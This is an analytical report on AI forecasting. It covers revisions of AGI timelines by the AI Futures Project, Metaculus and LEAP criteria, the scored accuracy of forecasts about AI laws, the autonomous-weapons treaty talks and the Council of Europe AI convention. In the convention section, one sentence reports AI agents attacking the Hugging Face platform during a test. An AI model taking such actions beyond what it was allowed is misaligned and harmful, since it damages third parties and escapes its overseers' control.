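In January, newspapers reported that the *AI 2027* team was moving its forecast dates back. Five days after METR reported that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the team brought its dates forward by roughly one to three years. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that they all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

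### How the dates moved

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the history of the group's forecasts up to January 2026. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The April 2026 row applies the shift of about a year and a half that the group announced that month.

| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
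|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

By November 2026, the authors gave a 35% to 65% chance that such AI would arrive before 2028.

The press made January's later forecasts look like a bigger change than they were. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* contrasted the scenario's 2027 with a new date of 2034 for superintelligence. But 2027 had been Kokotajlo's most likely year, and the new model's website used Lifland's settings by default. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved by about two and a half years. Malcolm Murray said that many people had also moved their dates later during 2025 because AI's performance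 was so uneven, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian account of a Guardian article.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its predecessor had, largely because the group expected AI to speed up research less before that point. METR's November report has since provided evidence against that assumption.

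By then, the dates had already started to move earlier again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a company would keep even if it meant losing all its human programmers. Newer models had continued the fast trend in METR's time horizon. Kokotajlo had also been impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and he cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one. If horizons double every four months, that change alone moves the forecast about six months earlier.

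A simple model published in August shows how sensitive these dates are. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, start with U, the factor by which AI speeds up coding today, and assume that U − 1 doubles every d months until the speed-up reaches the level of an automated coder, U*. The wait is then

months = d × log₂((U* − 1) / (U − 1))

Kokotajlo assumed a speed-up of 2 today, a speed-up of 20 for an automated coder and a doubling time of five months, which give a forecast of 21 months, or May 2028. However, people disagree about the present speed-up. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, probably an underestimate, while Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to May 2029, and starting from 4 moves it to September 2027. Disagreement about the present speed-up alone therefore changes the forecast by 20 months.

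Kokotajlo's overall median in August, which drew on several methods, was November 2027. Lifland's was January 2030, and he gave a 10% chance that an automated coder would arrive after October 2070.

The AI Futures Project also changed what it was forecasting. Since August, its dates have assumed that AI develops as fast as technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. It admitted that it had not been clear about this before, and that its published materials had implied the opposite. If governments or companies do slow AI down, a late arrival will not count as a missed forecast.

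### When a revision is a mistake

A forecaster who expects to raise a probability next month should raise it today. If A is the event and E is some piece of news that may or may not come, then

P(A) = P(E) × P(A given E) + P(not E) × P(A given not E)

so today's probability equals the average of the probabilities the forecaster may hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose someone gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2030. They think there is a one-in-four chance that the coming year brings a breakthrough, after which they would say 60%. Otherwise they would say 20%. The average is 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30%, as it should be.

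In this example the forecaster will probably lower the estimate, since that happens three times in four. A rise is rarer but larger, so the average expected change is zero. Forecasters make a mistake when they hold a probability that they expect, on average, to be higher or lower later. A big jump after surprising news doesn't show that mistake, and neither does a single small move in a direction the forecaster expected.

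The same mathematics limits how much a forecast should swing. If a forecaster follows the rule, the squares of all the changes from the first forecast p to the final outcome add up, on average, to p(1 − p). For a 30% forecast, that is 0.21. A swing of 20 percentage points adds 0.04, so five such swings add 0.20, nearly the whole amount. Someone whose forecasts move much more than this over many questions is probably reacting to noise. This test requires a series of probabilities for a fixed year, but forecasters more often publish medians.

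Medians, by contrast, move later whenever time passes and nothing happens. This affects the best-known crowd forecast, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). Lifland forecast 2041 when he answered that question in 2020. Manifold's betting market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* recorded a Metaculus median of 18 October 2025, which has since passed. At the end of 2024, the Metaculus median was 14 October 2026. It had moved to April 2027 by August 2025, to 11 April 2028 by April 2026, and to 23 August 2028 by late July 2026.

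Between August 2025 and July 2026, the crowd's median date moved 16 months later in 11 months, although METR's 50% time horizon rose from about two hours to the 16-hour limit of its tasks. The passage of time can explain most of that shift. At the end of 2024 the crowd gave a 25% chance by September 2025, 50% by October 2026 and 75% by May 2029. Drawing straight lines between those points puts about 45% of the probability before late July 2026. Removing that 45%, because the event had not happened by then, moves the median to early 2029. The actual median was about five months earlier, so the crowd seems to have taken other news as a mild reason to expect the event sooner. This calculation is crude, and the crowd's membership partly changed during those 19 months.

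The median forecast for Metaculus's harder question, about the "first general AI system", moved slightly in the opposite direction, from about 2033 in early 2026 to October 2032 in late July.

Lifland's early revisions look more like a real mistake. Between 2021 and April 2025 he recorded five changes, from 2060 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and 2031, each to an earlier date. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all five going in the same direction would be 1 in 16. The true chance should be lower, because the passage of time tends to push forecasts later. He has explained part of the error. In 2021 he discounted short timelines because he thought that people who choose to work on AI are biased towards them, and in 2022 he wrote that he had "badly underestimated" progress on two benchmarks. After April 2025 his dates moved later, then earlier again, which is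 closer to the pattern expected from a forecaster who has stopped making the same mistake.

### Was the November revision justified?

In August, Kokotajlo's model had given less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that the group infers from METR's report. To reach even odds, someone who starts at 4% needs evidence that is 24 times as likely if the speed-up is real as if it isn't. The public part of METR's report is probably not that strong. METR said it would not be surprised if Anthropic's overall pace were anywhere from 1.3 to three times the historical rate, and Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes an unnamed sceptic who wrote that the report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

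Lifland and colleagues reply that the 4% came from a model that may have been wrong in several ways, which they list. They also find that their conclusion holds even if AI doesn't speed up research any further, because extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line gives a superhuman researcher by about the end of 2027. Their other methods give medians from February 2027 to mid-2028. This agreement is weaker than it looks, because most of the methods use METR's estimate or data from Anthropic, and an error in those would move several dates together.

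The blogger thezvi thinks the group has gone somewhat too far, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. But he argues that many people were only correcting an earlier failure, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their faster internal progress for months, and he asks what those people had expected METR to find. By the rule above, anyone who expected METR to confirm the companies' accounts should have changed their forecast before the report came out. Kokotajlo can answer that he did not expect METR to confirm them, but then his critics can ask why he gave them so little weight.

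Other well-known forecasters also became more alarmed in November. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, said there was a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Mother Jones calls that timing an outlier even among the people most worried about AI. It also notes that they form a small community, and that Christiano and Cotra are married to each other. Forecasters who change their minds after reading the same report do not provide independent evidence.

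But forecasts of short timelines predate METR's report. In October, former Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner said superintelligence could be 12 to 18 months away, according to NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*.

### The Metaculus question, criterion by criterion

The forecasting question about "weakly general AI" has peculiar criteria, even though it sounds like a question about AGI. The criteria come from a version of the question that Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* preserves under the original name. A single system has to meet all of them, and the tasks chosen are ones that a typical college-educated person could do easily.

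| Requirement | Closest public result | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award | Judges have mistaken language models for people in short text chats | Arguably |
| Score 90% on Winogrande, which tests whether a program can tell what a pronoun refers to | Google reported just over 90% for its PaLM 2 model in 2023 | Yes |
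| Reach the 75th percentile on SAT mathematics from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | OpenAI reported 700 out of 800 for GPT-4 in 2023 | The score, yes; outsiders can't check the training data |
| Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Specialised programs have mastered the game with far more practice | No well-known case |
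| Be "unified", so that it can, for example, explain its answers and describe what it sees in the game | Current models can discuss both text and images | Probably, but untested together |

The question seems to remain open because of the game and the requirement for a unified system. One trader on Manifold bet against weak AGI by the end of 2025 for those two reasons. Yet by September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could handle the unfamiliar puzzle games of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, so a leading model might well manage the 1984 Atari game if someone ran the test properly. AI companies have little commercial reason to run it. The median of August 2028 may therefore partly reflect when forecasters expect someone to run the test.

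A strict judge could also use the limit on training data to disqualify every leading model, even one that could answer the exam's questions easily. Developers train on huge collections of web pages, which probably contain more than ten SAT exams.

A developer's credible statement that its system meets the criteria is enough to resolve the question. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. The official date would be the day someone first publicly described the system and its capabilities, even if the vote came much later. Under these rules, "weakly general AI" could therefore arrive months before people agree that it has.

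Metaculus's harder question requires a two-hour Turing test in which judges can send text, images and audio and try to expose the machine, according to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies its criteria. Sarma and colleagues note that some of the Metaculus criteria also cover robotics. A system with no robot body could therefore do all the cognitive work in the economy without meeting the criteria.

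### Asking a panel instead

The LEAP panel avoids such technicalities by asking whether most of its own members will agree that AGI exists. In spring 2026, the median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

The condition is easy to lose when people quote the date. An 80% chance of agreement before 2100, with half of it by 2050, comes to about a 40% chance by 2050. Reaching 50% overall takes 62.5% of the conditional distribution, so the panel's unconditional median is later than 2050. (This is approximate, because the median answers to two questions need not come from the same person.)

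The definition is also demanding. It requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so an AI that remained mediocre in just one of them would not qualify as AGI.

But a strict definition cannot explain why LEAP's date is so late. The AI Futures forecasters use a definition about as strict, matching top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, yet in April 2026 their medians were around 2029 and 2033, roughly two decades earlier than LEAP's. Sarma and colleagues conclude more generally that people with similar training, working at the same organisation and looking at the same data, often disagree greatly even when they use the same definition.

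One advantage of asking a panel is that a minor test, such as playing an old video game, cannot delay the answer. The panel would presumably recognise a system that transformed every office in the world. But its members may interpret "every occupation" differently, and they may need years of experience with a system before they trust it. Agreement could also become harder if people lose interest in the term. According to Antena 3, Henry Papadatos, director of the French organisation SaferAI, says that "AGI" made sense when AI could only play chess or Go, but means less now that systems are already fairly general.

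### Has AGI already arrived?

The dispute over GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 showed how people might disagree about whether AGI has arrived. OpenAI said that Astra had saturated ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player must work out without instructions. In March, every leading model had scored below 1%. The ARC Prize Foundation published both of Astra's scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, on the same day and declined to call the model AGI.

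The two scores differ because of the software around the model. The lower score comes from a standard set-up that the foundation uses for every company's models, and the higher one comes from a set-up with OpenAI's own tools for managing what information the model can see during a long game. The standard set-up allows a fairer comparison between models, but the other may be closer to what customers get, since they use a model together with its maker's tools. A forecast that AI would master ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 could therefore be right or wrong depending on whether "AI" means the model or the whole product.

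Neither score shows whether Astra is AGI, because games with clear rules and a definite end are a small part of cognitive work. Gary Marcus rejected the claim within days of the launch. The sceptics' best evidence is the gap between benchmarks and ordinary work. Naam finds that this gap is growing, based on data from OpenAI and Google about how their own staff use AI. He had little comparable data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration, so his argument may not hold there.

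Turner calls AI's abilities "spiky". He thinks the models are already superintelligent in many ways at mathematics but still lack some common sense. Newer models are still uneven. In December, Zvi wrote in *AI #197* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was more intelligent but less useful in many respects, and he continued to work mainly with Claude Opus 5.5.

Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives some support to the opposite view. It argues that AI is in one sense already smart enough for most knowledge work, since it can answer questions in quantum physics, but is held back by confusion, poor awareness of its situation, a lack of initiative and a tendency to make things up. That is a reasonable description of current models, but an employer who needs a job done would not count such an unreliable system as AGI.

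A similar dispute may soon arise over Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits the company for making a prediction, but had to supply a more precise definition to make it testable. The post gives the prediction about a 6% chance of coming true under that definition, which Anthropic has not agreed to be judged by.

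### One system, several verdicts

Suppose that in 2029 a company has an AI system that can do nine out of ten knowledge-work jobs. It still does badly at the rest, has no robot body, and few employers have started to use it. The forecasts would then come out as follows:

| Forecast | Central date | Has the event happened? |
|---|---|---|
| Astral Codex Ten: AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 | Yes, five years early |
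| Metaculus: weakly general AI | August 2028 | Only if someone has tested it on *Montezuma's Revenge* |
| AI Futures Project: matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 | No |
| Metaculus: first general AI system | October 2032 | No, if the robotics requirement stands |
| LEAP: panel agrees that AI beats top professionals in every non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens by 2100 | No |
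| Transformative AI, on the scale of the industrial revolution | Varies | No |

All six verdicts concern the same machine, and disagreement of this kind could last for years. Astral Codex Ten gives only even odds that, once AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, it will be doing half of them within ten years. It gives the same odds that AI will be clearly smarter than the greatest human experts in most fields within four years of reaching that 90% threshold. If both guesses are about right, superhuman AI could exist while most offices still rely on human labour, and people who judge AI by its economic effects would not yet agree that AGI had arrived.

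Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments avoid the problem by tying their plans to observable events, such as an AI system completing weeks-long software projects on its own, or AI automating more than half of AI research. People would argue about whether these had happened too, especially the second, which depends on data that only the companies hold. But an official could check them without first deciding what counts as AGI.

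## Have predictions about AI laws and treaties come true?

Forecasts about laws are easier to score than forecasts about AGI, because legislators vote on a known day and publish what they have passed. Forecasts about AI law have been roughly as accurate as forecasts about AI itself, though the evidence is limited. Official deadlines have been less reliable. In 2026 the European Union (EU) postponed a central part of its AI Act, and governments failed to agree on a treaty on autonomous weapons by the UN Secretary-General's target date. But California and New York passed AI safety laws that forecasters had given only about even odds.

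A deadline is different from a forecast. An official can call for a treaty by 2026 while privately giving it a 5% chance, and legislators can write a date into a law and change it later. So a missed deadline doesn't show that anyone forecast badly, but forecasters can use it to judge how much to trust the next deadline.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT's release. The draft regulated AI by use. It banned a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their behaviour, and placed strict duties on high-risk ones, such as screening job applicants. It had no separate rules for general-purpose models, which have thousands of possible uses. Lawmakers added rules for these models during the negotiations. Someone who predicted in 2021 that the EU would pass the Act by mid-2024 would have been right, but could easily have failed to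 foresee those rules, which are the part of the Act most relevant to AGI.

The EU AI Act's rules for foundation models, the large models on which companies build other products, were in doubt until late in the process. In October 2023 RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023) asked Metaculus users, *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?* The next month France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models, but negotiators kept them in the deal they reached in December. The crowd's final forecast was 99%, but it deserves little credit because the question stayed open until the EU published the law in July 2024, long after negotiators had settled the text.

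In *When will the EU pass the AI Act?* (PhilippSchoenegger, 2021), the crowd's final forecast was 30 May 2024, nine days after the true date. When the crowd made that forecast, the European Parliament had already approved the Act and little was left but a formal vote by the member states, so the accuracy is much less impressive than it would have been in 2021.

Other questions closed before the outcome was obvious. Forecasters answering Metaculus' *Will the EU Parliament endorse a negotiating mandate for the AI Act* (2023) gave a 62% chance that Parliament would agree on its position by mid-June 2023, and it did. Parliament held its final vote in March 2024, though the vote had originally been planned for April, according to Slaughter and May's *Are you ready for the EU AI Act*. The law still had to go through language checks. Forecasters answering Good Judgment Open's *Will the adopted EU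 Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act be published* (2023) gave only a 16% chance of publication before 25 May, and the law had not been published by then.

The law set its own dates for when companies must comply, and in July 2026 the EU changed two of them:

| Rules | Date in the 2024 law | Date after the 2026 change |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
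| High-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

On the day the European Parliament approved the AI Act by 523 votes to 46, Meyer (2024) reported in *Here’s what’s in the EU AI Act, which just got approved* that the Act would take effect in stages between the end of 2024 and mid-2026. Treated as a forecast, this schedule was off by about two months for the first stage and two years for the last. Even overwhelming support for a law is therefore weak evidence that it will take effect on schedule.

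### Laws in the United States

RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* ended at a 1% chance of a binding federal AI law before 2026, and Congress passed none. President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety was easier to undo than a law. Metaculus' *Will the Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development* (2024) gave a crowd forecast of 88.5% that a president would revoke or amend the order before November 2028. Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025, on his first day in office.

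The states moved faster. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. Traders in Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* put the chance of a veto at 77%. Governor Gavin Newsom did veto it, and an opponent of the bill celebrated in a letter, *A victory for innovation and open source*. Juris (2025) reports that on 29 September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law that requires leading developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. In an earlier copy of Manifold's *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?*, traders gave such a law a 52% chance.

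New York followed in December 2025, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, which has similar aims. Before the outcome was known, Good Judgment Open's *Will the State of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)* (2025) showed a forecast of 58.8%, up almost 28 points in one day.

Both states acted while some politicians in Washington were trying to stop them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have barred states from enforcing AI regulations for ten years. The Senate removed that provision on 1 July, which Hung (2026) describes in *State Autonomy in AI Governance* as a clear rejection of the idea. The vote was 99 to 1, according to State of AI Report's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?*. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

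After that order, in early 2026, forecasters answering Good Judgment Open's *Before 10 October 2026, will a California state or US federal court* (2025) gave a 72% chance that a court would block at least part of SB 53 by the deadline. No court appears to have done so.

The administration had more success in Colorado, which in 2024 became the first state to pass a broad AI law. National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) describes what happened next. The legislature delayed the law by five months, and in April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop it. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, which Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* says was its first such move against a state AI law. A judge suspended enforcement, and in May the state replaced the law with a narrower one on automated decisions, whose rules start in January 2027.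 A forecast that Colorado would pass a broad AI law came true, but one that companies would have to obey it by mid-2026 did not, because the original law never took effect.

The first draft of Texas's AI law resembled Colorado's, but the version that passed bans a short list of intentional harms. It took effect on time in January 2026, and California's SB 53 also met its start date. In both Europe and the United States, laws that impose broad duties seem to be delayed more often than those that impose narrow ones, although there are exceptions. For example, California postponed a law on labelling AI-generated content by seven months because companies found it hard to implement.

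In January 2026, traders in Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute* gave a 37% chance that a new federal law or executive order would impose a safety requirement on AI developers by the end of the year. The market was very small, so the figure may reflect only a few people's opinions.

### Are forecasts about law better than forecasts about technology?

Nine of these questions have a recorded forecast and a known outcome. One of them, about legal personhood for AI, dates from well before the AI Act.

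| Event | Forecast | Happened? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament agrees on its position by mid-June 2023 | 62% | Yes | 0.14 |
| EU publishes the AI Act before 25 May 2024 | 16% | No | 0.03 |
| AI Act covers foundation models | 99% | Yes | Under 0.01 |
| European Parliament passes rules on AI personhood | 25% | Yes | 0.56 |
| Congress passes a binding AI law before 2026 | 1% | No | Under 0.01 |
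| A president revokes or amends Biden's order before November 2028 | 88.5% | Yes | 0.01 |
| Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | 77% | Yes | 0.05 |
| California passes an AI safety law in 2025 | 52% | Yes | 0.23 |
| New York's RAISE Act becomes law before 7 February 2026 | 58.8% | Yes | 0.17 |

The average Brier score for these nine forecasts is 0.13. A perfectly calibrated forecast of p has an expected score of p(1 − p), which averages 0.15 for these nine, so the crowds did about as well as expected for well-calibrated forecasts. If the court question on SB 53 counts as a miss, the average rises to 0.17, which is still compatible with good calibration because there are only ten questions.

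Almost half of the total error comes from one Metaculus question, *Will the European Parliament pass rules granting AI personhood, among other provisions?* It appears to concern a 2017 resolution in which Parliament only asked the Commission to consider a special legal status for advanced robots. No EU law grants such a status. A forecaster who said 25% because real legal personhood was unlikely scored very badly despite understanding the politics well.

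For comparison, Metaculus found an average score of 0.207 on 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI. Some were about legislation, but Metaculus did not score these separately. The site has since grouped 42 questions in *Regulation of AI* (2023), which would be a better sample than nine questions from different places.

The gap between 0.13 and 0.207 doesn't show that laws are easier to predict, because Metaculus averaged each forecast over the whole life of its question, whereas most of the nine figures above come from near the end, when forecasters knew more. The day before it jumped, the RAISE Act forecast was about 31%, which would have scored 0.47 instead of 0.17. Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2026, will the US Senate pass "reconciliation" legislation* (2025) is an extreme case, showing a 3% chance of a ban on state AI rules. That figure had not moved for a month and the question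 opened on 6 June, so it must come from after the Senate's vote on 1 July.

In an older study of mostly technical forecasts, *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, Charles Dillon looked at 41 questions about whether some AI development would happen by a given date. The crowd's probabilities implied that about 17 would happen, but only 11 did. Dillon calls this weak evidence, partly because the questions were not independent. Forecasters seem to have switched to the opposite error in the recent tournaments, so any comparison between law and technology also depends on the years it covers.

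A longer record comes from the State of AI Report, an annual review of AI research, business and politics. Each edition makes around ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following edition grades them. State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025. Sorting the scorecard in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) by its topic labels gives these results:

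| Topic | Predictions | Hits | Partial hits | Misses | Full hits only | With half credit for partial hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 7 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 43% | 64% |
| Geopolitics | 7 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 29% | 43% |
| Research | 18 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 56% | 64% |
| All topics | 69 | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% |

If partly correct predictions get half credit, the policy and research predictions score the same. If only fully correct predictions count, research scores 13 percentage points higher, but each policy prediction is worth 14 points, so one more correct policy prediction would have closed the gap. The forecasters concluded that they were better at predicting technology than governments. Their figures support this for geopolitics but not for policy.

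Several of the policy predictions were hardly about law. Two that came true were that AI companies would change how they collect data and that regulators would investigate Microsoft's deal with OpenAI. The third, made in 2023, was that global AI governance would make little progress beyond voluntary commitments. It bears directly on treaties, but it was a prediction that little would change.

The authors grade their own work, and some of the partial hits are generous. In 2025 they predicted that Trump would issue an order banning state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. They wrote beforehand that they would accept a miss if the lawsuits didn't reach the Court in time. When no such ruling came, they awarded a partial hit because Trump had issued an order. They gave another partial hit to a prediction about an investigation into election misuse, explaining, "Not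 yet, but there's still time." If both counted as misses, the policy score would fall from 64% to 50%.

The forecasters graded their technical predictions just as leniently. In 2021 they predicted that small image-recognition models would match the best system with a tenth of its parameters. They counted this as a hit when a model with about a fifth of the parameters nearly matched it.

Some predictions about governments failed only because they were early. The 2018 edition predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. This was scored as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. The 2024 edition predicted that the EU would enforce its AI Act more softly than planned, which was scored as a partial hit in 2025. A year later, the EU postponed the Act's high-risk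 rules, which made the prediction look considerably more accurate.

### The autonomous weapons talks

A few governments can block a treaty that all the others want, an obstacle that most national laws don't face. The clearest recent example concerns lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. States have discussed them for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a legally binding agreement by the end of 2026.

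Support for an agreement grew as the date approached. *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026), by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, says that more than 70 states declared in September that they were willing to start negotiations, and that states had already agreed on a draft text by consensus. In a UN General Assembly committee in October, 163 states backed a resolution calling for negotiations. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, then proposed starting negotiations at the CCW's review conference in Geneva in November.

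The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 of the 128 member states wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The CCW decides by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. Russia's objections to procedure had also forced the cancellation of several meetings earlier in the week.

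Under a consensus rule, the number of supporters is a poor guide to the outcome. If each of the 128 members independently had a 99% chance of going along with a proposal, the chance that nobody would object would be 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28%. In reality the objectors were few and well known, so a forecaster would have done better to estimate how likely the United States and Russia were to change their positions than to count the countries in favour.

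The members did agree to work on an instrument for two more years. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate says "develop" instead. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) says a group of government experts will draft the instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the possibility of a binding agreement was "still open".

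Nations have therefore missed Guterres's target by at least two years. Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) quotes one campaigner who called the outcome "pushing the can down the road", whereas Nakamitsu called it a significant achievement. Her view has some merit, because the members have moved from discussing the subject to drafting an instrument. But 2028 is only the date for a possible text. A binding version would need ratification, and the governments that blocked a treaty in 2026 could do so again.

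Supporters could also negotiate among themselves outside the CCW, as states did for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. That might produce a binding treaty sooner, but the treaty would not bind the United States or Russia unless they joined. A prediction of "a binding treaty on autonomous weapons" could then be true or false depending on which countries, if any, it said must take part.

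### Red lines and the politics of *AI 2027*

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, launched a broader demand, the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on enforceable bans on certain AI behaviors and uses. The UN Security Council discussed AI risks in September 2026, but the deadline will almost certainly pass without such an agreement, since the Geneva conference could not commit to binding rules even on one kind of weapon. The signatories gave no probability and may have chosen an early date to put pressure on governments, so missing the deadline would be weak evidence about their ability to forecast.

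The political predictions in *AI 2027* are easier to treat as forecasts because the scenario was meant to be plausible. Its boldest claim for 2026 is that China effectively nationalises its AI research in the middle of the year and concentrates its computing power in one huge secure zone beside a nuclear power station. There is no public sign of this. In July 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached first place on a public leaderboard for web development, according to State of AI Report. That suggests at least one leading Chinese company was still releasing its own products, although a secret programme could exist alongside them.

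*AI 2027* predicted American military contracts with AI companies too late. In the scenario, the Defense Department begins to contract directly with the leading AI company in late 2026. It actually awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million in June 2025, two months after the scenario appeared, and gave similar contracts to Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. Diplomacy may also have started earlier than in the scenario, where American officials begin to sketch an AI arms control treaty in August 2027. The United States and China agreed to talks on AI in September 2026, though that is a much smaller step than drafting a treaty.

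The scenario's most consequential political claims are about 2027, including China's theft of the leading American model in February and a struggle later that year inside the US government over whether to slow AI down. Even after February 2027, outsiders may have trouble telling whether the theft happened, because the company and the two governments might not announce it.

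## Could transformative AI arrive before a binding treaty on it?

If transformative AI arrives within the next two or three years, it will almost certainly come before a binding treaty on it, because governments have not started to negotiate one that would cover the most advanced systems and include both the United States and China. If it takes several decades, a treaty could well come first. The answer also depends on what counts as a treaty. A treaty on AI already exists, but it isn't in force and mostly leaves out the work that could lead to AGI.

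### What would count

A treaty goes through four stages. Negotiators adopt a final text, and governments then sign it. Signing shows support and creates only a weak duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose while deciding whether to join. A state accepts the full obligations only when it ratifies, usually with its parliament's approval. In the United States, ratification needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. Even then, the obligations start only when the treaty enters into force, usually after a set number of ratifications.

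These stages can be decades apart. The UN adopted a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1996, but it is still not in force. Someone who predicted in 1990 that the world would have such a treaty by 2000 would have been right about adoption but wrong about entry into force.

Membership also matters. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has been in force since 2021, but no country with nuclear weapons belongs to it. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us* warns that UN efforts on AI could face a similar problem. An AI treaty without the United States and China would likewise leave out the two countries where most of the leading developers are based.

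Finally, a treaty could bind both countries without covering the development of the most capable models. Rules on how the police use AI, for instance, would not affect how a company trains its next model. In *AI 2027*, the decisive steps happen inside a company using its own unreleased AI, so rules that applied only once a model was released would come too late.

By a strict standard, a treaty counts only if it is in force, the United States and China have both ratified it, and it limits frontier AI development or requires checks before release. Under a looser standard, we should expect a treaty sooner.

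### The treaty that already exists

The closest candidate is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 European states, separate from the EU, but countries outside Europe can also join the convention.

Members must apply the convention to AI used by public authorities, or by private firms acting for them. Members must also "address" the risks from other private firms' use of AI, either by applying the convention's principles to those firms or by taking "other appropriate measures". Norway has chosen the first option and Ukraine the second. The EU will mainly rely on its AI Act.

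The convention's exemptions are broad. It does not cover national defence, and members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless developers test them in a way that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company that trained a superhuman AI researcher and kept it in-house could argue that the system was still in development. The exception for testing might cover something like July's attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test, but it would not cover the training. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, also expects the exemptions to limit the convention's effect.

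The convention isn't in force either. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, it had 21 signatories in late October 2026, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but not China. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026, and there is no sign that anyone else has since.

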